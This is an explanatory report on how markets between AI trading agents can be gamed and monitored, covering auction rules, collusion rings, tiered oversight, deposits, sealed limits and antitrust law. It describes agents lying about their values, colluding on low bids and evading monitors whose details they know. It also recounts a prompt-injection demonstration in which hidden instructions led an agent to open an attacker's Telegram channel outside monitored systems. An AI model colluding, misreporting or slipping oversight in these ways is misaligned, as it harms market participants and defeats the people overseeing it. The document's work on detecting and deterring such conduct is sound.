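In an experiment, one agent at a time searched for a profitable lie about its values, at 20 combinations of market size and capacity. With VCG payments and nested limits, no lie was profitable. With crossing limits and the simple rule, lying was profitable at exactly the 13 combinations where the rule failed to find the best allocation. An operator that takes computational shortcuts can therefore lose the incentive for honesty that VCG is supposed to provide.

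The same study also tested a market that raises prices where demand exceeds capacity and lowers them where it doesn't. After 15 steps, it gives priority to the agents that report the largest gain. One agent could profit from lying at 12 of the 20 combinations even when the limits were nested, most often by overstating its values by 10% to 30%. The share of runs with a profitable lie rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% when capacity fell to a tenth of that. Such lies would be hard to spot, because honest limits also rise in a shortage.

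These tests didn't include collusion rings. Lovén and colleagues state that the VCG guarantee doesn't cover groups of agents, a misbehaving operator, or gains spread over several rounds.

Trivedi and colleagues ask whether a simple first-price auction sends each prompt to the right agent. In theory, bid shading could reduce the total value created to 63% of the best possible, or to 86.5% if the agents' values are independent. In a simulated auction between 110 language models, the total value was 99.2% of the best possible, and 98.8% when they searched for a particularly bad equilibrium.

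Close competition explains much of this. If a second bidder always values the prompt at no less than half the expected best value, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%. A platform can get the same guarantee by entering its own model if that model is worth half the best value on average and the platform announces its bid in advance, which makes the bid a reserve price rather than a shill bid.

The simulations also show how much honest shading can vary. The winner bid 12% below its value when four similar general-purpose models competed, and 29% below when one general-purpose model faced three weak or specialised ones. A monitor calibrated on the first market would flag honest bids in the second as suspicious.

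High efficiency is weak evidence that there is no ring, because efficiency depends on who wins, not on what the winner pays. The earlier ring whose members bid a quarter of their limits was fully efficient, but it cost the seller half its revenue.

Auctions in which providers compete to serve a user have the same weakness. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reverse second-price auction for answers from language models, because charging for compute rewards providers for using more than a task needs. In the paper's example, the best provider can create $1.15 of value after costs and its rival $0.50. The auction guarantees the user at least $0.50 of value, but if the rival agrees not to bid, the user loses that guarantee and the winner can keep nearly all of the $1.15.

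### What each rule costs

Under Komo and colleagues' assumptions, the four standard auctions earn the same revenue on average if everyone follows the rules and the reserve price is set correctly.

| Rule | Is it best for a lone bidder to be truthful? | Rounds | What the operator still has to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | One | Shill bids, misreported bids and rings whose members have no reason to cheat |
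| Sealed first-price | No | One | Inflated numbers of bidders, and low bids that algorithms learn together |
| Ascending | Yes | Many | Shill bids by a seller that knows the limits, and rings |
| Descending | No | Many | The same as in a sealed first-price auction, with less evidence |
| Posted price | Yes | One | Extra names and rings when supply is short |

Some auction formats are too slow for some uses. A descending auction that starts at $4.00 and drops one cent every tenth of a second takes 20 seconds to reach $2.00. That delay is acceptable for an hour of GPU time but not for a prompt whose sender is waiting for an answer.

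A descending auction protects strongly against shill bids, but it ends with the first acceptance and so leaves no losing bids to check for collusion. This rules out screens that look for bids that are too close together, move together or leave a gap below the winning bid. Schurter's test could still run because it needs only the winning bids and the winners' identities. An operator that worries more about collusion among bidders than about shill bids from sellers may therefore prefer sealed first-price bids, which it can store.

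Bidders don't have to report anything under a posted price, so they have little to lie about, but somebody has to choose the price. In Lovén and colleagues' simulations with high demand, a posted price that followed demand achieved 91% to 97% of the best possible value, compared with 90% to 98% for the price-adjustment market with honest agents. The posted price did better in four of the six cases. A provider that already knows its demand well may lose very little value by giving up the auction.

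More competition helps under most of these rules. Kudva and colleagues study VCG auctions in which bidders' limits are drawn independently from one distribution. They prove that adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders makes the auction create, on average, at least as much value as the original market would have created without collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that adding a third bidder to a first-price auction raised revenue but didn't end the low bidding. In both cases, the new bidders have to be independent of the existing ones.

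## How could a market between AI agents be monitored?

Suppose a marketplace sells GPU-hours from several providers once a minute, in sealed first-price auctions, to 100 trading agents with different principals. Nobody appears to have run a complete monitoring process for such a market. The process below combines three sets of proposals with detection methods that researchers have tested separately. The way the parts fit together is an inference.

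*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts measures against human cartels to AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists controls for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes rules for markets between agents and builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025).

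### Registering agents and their owners

The market operator needs to know who owns an agent before it can bid. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. If each agent signs its bids with a secret key, anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

The operator should also record which model and version each agent uses. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms require documentation of an agent's model, training data and objectives. By inference, it would also be useful to record which company supplies the agent and which other principals that company bids for, because it may see several rivals' limits.

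An identity check doesn't always show who controls an agent. One person can set up two companies, and both would pass. The operator could compare payment accounts and ownership registers, but a careful owner can put a company in a relative's or business partner's name.

Registering only the model would be even weaker. Idowu and colleagues point out that after a penalty on "Model A", its developer could change it slightly and return with "Model A.1". Penalties should therefore apply to the owner.

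### Keeping bids, messages and prompts

The marketplace operator already has every bid, including the losing bids that most statistical tests for collusion need. Idowu and colleagues propose also logging the agents' messages, prompts, actions and use of stored memory. Investigators need these records to rerun an agent's decision with one sentence of its input changed. Some rings of human colluders delayed their secret payments for almost a year, so the marketplace should probably keep its records for several years.

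Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that makes tampering visible. Each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old bid would change every later code. The operator could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless it regularly gives the latest code to an outsider. Reid and colleagues add that each participant should sign the records of its own agents. A signature shows that the participant stands by a record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

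The log also does not record what happens outside the marketplace. An article on the news site PYMNTS warns that agents bargaining privately, for example over the last seat on a flight, could reach cartel-like outcomes and leave no trace for enforcers. Reid and colleagues recommend restricting agents to monitored channels, but an attacker may be able to lead an agent away from them. They describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. The agents' principals can also talk to each other directly, for example by telephone.

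### Screening everyone and testing a few

Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Automated monitors watch all activity and flag anomalies. A second automated level can put a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. Human experts decide the most complex, novel or serious cases.

In the GPU-hour auction, the first level would screen bids with tests that take little compute, such as checking for pairs of agents whose bids move together. The second level would run regret audits and replay tests on the flagged agents. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. Suppose 10 pairs collude. The screen catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest pairs, and the second level catches 80% of the colluding pairs it tests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

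| | Colluding pairs | Honest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the market | 10 | 4,940 |
| Flagged by the screen | 8 | 99 |
| Still flagged after the deeper test | 6 | 5 |

People would have to investigate about 11 pairs, and the process would miss four of the ten colluding pairs. These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. Real screens may do much worse, as Xu and colleagues found with Ethereum's block builders.

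Idowu and colleagues would also audit some agents at random, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the monitoring details secret from all agents. Agents that know the details could evade detection, as Japanese construction firms did when they hid their collusion after learning about a test for it. But secrecy also makes it harder for an accused principal to defend itself.

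A temporary hold can do serious damage before anyone has proved wrongdoing. A laboratory with a training run due on Friday may lose more from a two-day suspension than from a fine. A milder hold would let the agent keep bidding but require its principal to approve each purchase. Giving approval in every one-minute round would be impractical, so the principal might have to approve a block of purchases in advance.

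### Human inquiry, penalties and appeals

Human investigators can look for evidence outside the bids, such as whether the principals have met, whether one resold GPU-hours cheaply to the other, who wrote the agents' instructions and whether both firms bought the same software. They may also find an innocent explanation. For example, two small laboratories may have pooled their orders to rent a whole block of chips. The marketplace could permit such pooling if the laboratories declare it when they register.

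Investigators of human cartels rely heavily on confessions. The first member to confess can escape punishment, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others. Idowu and colleagues cite a truck cartel that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. The manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

One proposal is to reward agents that report collusion and hand over their logs. But agents could file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent that learned to bid low by trial and error may also have nothing to confess, because it may have no internal representation of collusion. Offering leniency to principals and software suppliers seems more practical, because they can produce contracts and emails.

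Idowu and colleagues describe penalties for proven misconduct, which increase with the seriousness of the case and the strength of the evidence. The operator might first restrict an agent's communication or access to valuable trades, then suspend it for a fixed period, and finally ban it.

Tomašev and colleagues would also require a deposit before an agent takes on important tasks. The agent would lose it automatically if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. The deposit has to be large to deter collusion. If two agents save 70 cents on each of 1,000 GPU-hours a day for 90 days, they gain $63,000. With a 25% chance of being caught, only a penalty above $252,000 would make collusion unprofitable on average. A student who rents one chip could not deposit that much, and driving small buyers away would leave fewer honest rivals. A deposit that grows with an agent's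 trading volume would reduce this problem.

Automatic forfeiture also seems premature when half the flags may be wrong. A fairer rule would hold the deposit until a person has decided the case and the principal has had time to appeal. For disputes over bargaining, Reid and colleagues recommend that the market's rules name arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance. The rules could likewise name a panel to hear appeals against penalties and the standards of evidence it would use. To keep the tests secret, the panel could show them only to an independent expert acting for the principal, and the expert could then rerun the disputed decisions.

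### Four ways to learn a limit

Investigators often need to know an agent's limit to interpret a low bid. They can estimate a range for the limit from outside prices, ask the principal, read the agent's instructions, or open a record of the limit that the principal sealed before trading.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside price range | The highest or lowest plausible limit | Needs a close match, which data rarely has | Nothing private |
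| Questions after a flag | The principal's explanation and supporting documents | The principal knows which answer would help it | Budgets and plans |
| The agent's instructions | The limit the agent actually used | It may differ from the principal's true limit | Limits and strategy |
| Sealed limit | The figure the principal chose before trading | The figure may have been false from the start | The limit, once opened |

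Investigators should check the outside range first because doing so takes little work and reveals nothing private. If the range doesn't explain the bid, they should probably secure the agent's records before questioning the principal, who will then know about the inquiry. If the principal claims a limit of $2.00, investigators can ask for a budget or rental contract that predates the flag.

Records of an agent's instructions must show every change and which version the agent had read when it bid. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. An investigator who saw only the final settings would misjudge the agent's behaviour.

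A firm may also have ordinary reasons to give its agent a lower limit than its true one. A manager willing to pay $3.00 may set the agent's limit at $2.50 to control spending and approve exceptions personally.

### Why a sealed limit may be false

The principal seals a limit by publishing a commitment, the same kind of code that can protect sealed bids, and opens it only for an auditor after a flag. It can't change the limit in between, and if the market accepts only one code per agent per round, it can't seal several figures and open the most convenient one. This use of sealed limits is an inference, and none of the three sets of proposals includes a test of it.

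The seal doesn't stop a principal from choosing a false limit at the start. In the earlier audit example, a buyer with a limit of $4.00 should have bid $2.00 but bid $1.00 to help a ring. If it had sealed a limit of $2.00, the low bid would have looked right. A seller could also seal a cost that is too high. A principal that isn't colluding might still seal a low figure because it fears a leak, so a false limit doesn't prove collusion.

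The operator could try to deter false limits by rejecting any bid above the sealed limit. In this example, that rule alone would achieve nothing, because an honest buyer with a limit of $4.00 would bid only $2.00 anyway.

It would work better if the operator announced a reserve price of $2.50 in some rounds, chosen at random after the principals had sealed their limits. If the rival bids stay the same, the buyer's best response is to bid $2.50. It would win 62.5% of the time and gain $1.50 on each win, or about 94 cents per reserve-price round on average. A buyer that had sealed a false limit of $2.00 couldn't bid and would miss that gain. With one such round in every 20, the false limit would cost it an average of about 5 cents a round. The operator would lose money too, because some GPU-hours would go unsold.

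Limits also change, so principals need to be able to seal new ones. A ring could exploit this by lowering a member's sealed limit whenever it is another member's turn to win. Auditors should therefore compare when different agents' limits change, as well as the limits themselves.

Disclosing agents' hidden limits could do more harm than the misconduct it is meant to uncover. Disclosed limits would help providers and colluding rings just as revealed bids in a truthful auction do, and rivals could work out how urgently a laboratory needs chips. When a limit is disclosed, only the auditor should see it, and any published decision should omit it or give a wide range instead.

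Cryptography could reduce what even the auditor sees. Tomašev and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its budget. By extension, it could prove that its sealed limit was between $2.00 and $2.50, or that it used a registered bidding rule to calculate its bid from that limit, but it couldn't prove that the sealed limit was the buyer's real limit.

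### Which parts have been tested?

The proposals contain little experimental evidence. Idowu and colleagues describe their work as mainly conceptual and say they haven't validated the full range of measures. Reid and colleagues present an analytical framework based on other people's research. The Google DeepMind papers are also proposals, and *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for supervised pilot projects, such as one that manages a university campus's energy grid.

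| Part of the process | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Identities linked to owners | Proposed for agent markets |
| Tamper-evident logs | Established cryptography, proposed for agent markets |
| Screens on bids | Real auctions, mostly with human bidders |
| Regret audits and replay tests | Simulated markets |
| Penalties | Use against human cartels and a simulation with simple pricing algorithms |
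| Leniency | Use against human cartels and a theoretical design for pricing algorithms |
| Sealed limits for audits | None found |

Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms and learned to collude. Chica and colleagues then changed the learning rule to penalize an agent whenever its platform's price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

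This shows that a penalty can change what an algorithm learns, but such a penalty would be hard to apply in a real market. The penalty was part of the software's learning rule, and a principal that profits from collusion has no reason to install it. The penalty would also fall on honest sellers with high costs.

Reid and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents hurt the organisation that uses them, but collusion usually benefits it. They therefore want the shared rules of a market to make controls compulsory for everyone. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such rules, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown counterparty there as a possible adversary. The process described above would not work there, because nobody could require registration or collect the logs.

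### What would a court need?

American law generally treats high or low prices as price fixing only if they result from an agreement. The federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both ban agreements to fix prices or rig bids, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Agents that independently arrive at the same low bids have made no such agreement, even if they hurt sellers just as much.

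Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. If American firms' margins rose in the same way without any agreement, the higher margins alone wouldn't make the firms liable.

Bid records can still support a collusion case. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* summarises an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, which lists parallel prices, widespread use of the same tool and actions against a firm's own economic interest among the possible signs of coordination. A regret audit might provide evidence that a firm acted against its own interest, but software that bids poorly could produce the same result.

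Messages are stronger evidence because, if one agent proposes a maximum bid and another accepts, the log contains something close to an agreement. But agents are not legal persons, and a court would have to decide whether their exchange binds principals who knew nothing about it. Investigators should therefore look for instructions that encouraged the deal, or for signs that a principal learned of it and let it continue.

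### Shared pricing software

Firms can also coordinate through a shared supplier. According to Kelley Drye's *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026), the US Department of Justice argues that competitors may be acting together if they use the same pricing algorithm, even one that only recommends prices. A department official has warned that criminal charges are possible if the competitors understand that the algorithm will use their private data to set one another's prices.

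Courts have reached different results on different facts. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software. Kelley Drye reports that the court said its analysis might change if the supplier had shared confidential data among the hotels. In the third quarter of 2026, another federal appeals court revived claims over shared pricing software, emphasising allegations about private data and common price recommendations, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

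These cases suggest that two laboratories whose agents merely use the same language model are more like the Las Vegas hotels, while a supplier that uses one laboratory's secret limit to set another's bid runs a much greater legal risk. None of the cases involved agents buying GPU-hours, however.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *AB 325* has made it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb explains that an algorithm is common if it has two or more users and uses competitors' data to set prices or commercial terms. Alston & Bird (2025) read competitors' data as including data that is already public. The law also creates liability for coercing others to adopt an algorithm's recommended prices.

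AB 325 doesn't ban tacit collusion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not cover much that wasn't already illegal. It may have a greater effect on procedure. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a plausible complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes it easier for a case to reach the stage where a court can order a company to hand over its logs. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the lower standard.

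Recent lawsuits mostly concern sellers' prices. In June 2026, California drivers sued petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP over an AI pricing tool, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). In October, a customer sued McDonald's over a tool that allegedly uses restaurants' private sales data to recommend menu prices. McDonald's denies the claims and says its franchisees set their own prices. Both cases were proposed class actions, and their claims are allegations rather than court findings.

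### European law and compute futures

European Union law applies to "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can cover looser forms of coordination. In *Eturas* (2016), a travel-booking platform had sent agencies a message about limiting online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that if an agency knew about the message, a court may presume it took part unless it publicly objected or reported the message. But sending the message didn't prove that an agency had read it.

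An agent could receive a proposal to coordinate prices and answer it overnight without telling its principal. A marketplace could reduce doubt about whether the principals knew by forwarding every such proposal to them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors hold a firm responsible for a pricing algorithm under its control.

Britain's competition authority fined the online poster seller Trod £163,371 in 2016. Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Because people made that agreement, the case doesn't settle what happens when agents make one by themselves.

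One party acting alone can manipulate a compute index. The US Commodity Exchange Act bans manipulating, or trying to manipulate, the price of a commodity or futures contract, with or without a partner. Exchanges are allowed to list only futures that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, so the CFTC's concerns about dominant suppliers matter to the planned compute contracts.

Intent is usually the difficult part to establish. If a learning algorithm discovered by trial and error that raising prices just before settlement is profitable, there may be no written plan to find. The rental marketplace's operator also can't see who holds the futures, so it would need an arrangement to share suspicious trades with the futures exchange or the CFTC.

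A private marketplace can set stricter rules than the law. For example, it could ban price signals between agents and suspend an agent on weaker evidence than a court would require. But those rules bind only the traders that have accepted them.

### Cost, privacy and the operator's interests

Replay tests are too expensive to run on every pair of agents. Suppose a test reruns 100 past decisions by each agent in a pair, 50 times each, at 1 cent per rerun. Testing the 107 flagged pairs in the example would cost $10,700, and testing all 4,950 pairs would cost $495,000. A market that sold 10,000 GPU-hours a day at $2.50 each would take in about $750,000 a month. Testing the flagged pairs monthly would cost 1.4% of that, before paying human investigators.

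Traders can also avoid monitoring by leaving the marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents may lose business if safety checks make them slower and more expensive. The same could happen to careful marketplaces. Private deals already account for most of the economic value in compute, so strict monitoring could push more trades to places where nobody keeps a log.

The logs would attract thieves because they contain limits, training schedules and business plans. To reduce the risk, each agent's supplier could keep the prompts and notes, while the operator held only the codes needed to detect changes to them. The supplier would release the records if the agent's activity was flagged. This protects privacy better than a central archive, but a supplier that took part in the collusion could claim to have lost the records.

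Xu and colleagues found a small correlation between agents built on the same model, so firms that share a model may seem to coordinate some bids when they don't. The operator could compare each suspicious pair with other pairs that use the same model, which is another reason to register models. But colluding firms could all choose the same model to benefit from the looser comparison. When a pair is flagged, it would be sensible to ask first for a technical change, such as different bidding software for one of the firms, and to penalize the firms only if there is evidence of contact. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms differed.

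The operator may be the least neutral party. If it earns a percentage of each sale, shill bids and collusion among sellers raise its income, while collusion among buyers lowers it. It would have a reason to investigate buyers thoroughly and leave sellers alone, much as ricardo.ch closed few of the accounts that had placed shill bids. A fixed fee per GPU-hour would weaken this incentive. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the people who run a system from those who set its detection thresholds, and adding outside audits.

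A US federal judge imposed outside supervision on a marketplace in September 2026, when she decided the remedies in the government's case against Google's advertising exchange. According to The Legal 500, she refused to order a sale of the exchange but required six years of oversight by a compliance monitor and a technical committee. She also required Google to let publishers access and export their own data. A compute marketplace could give its traders the same right from the start, so that buyers and sellers could run their own checks without relying on the operator.
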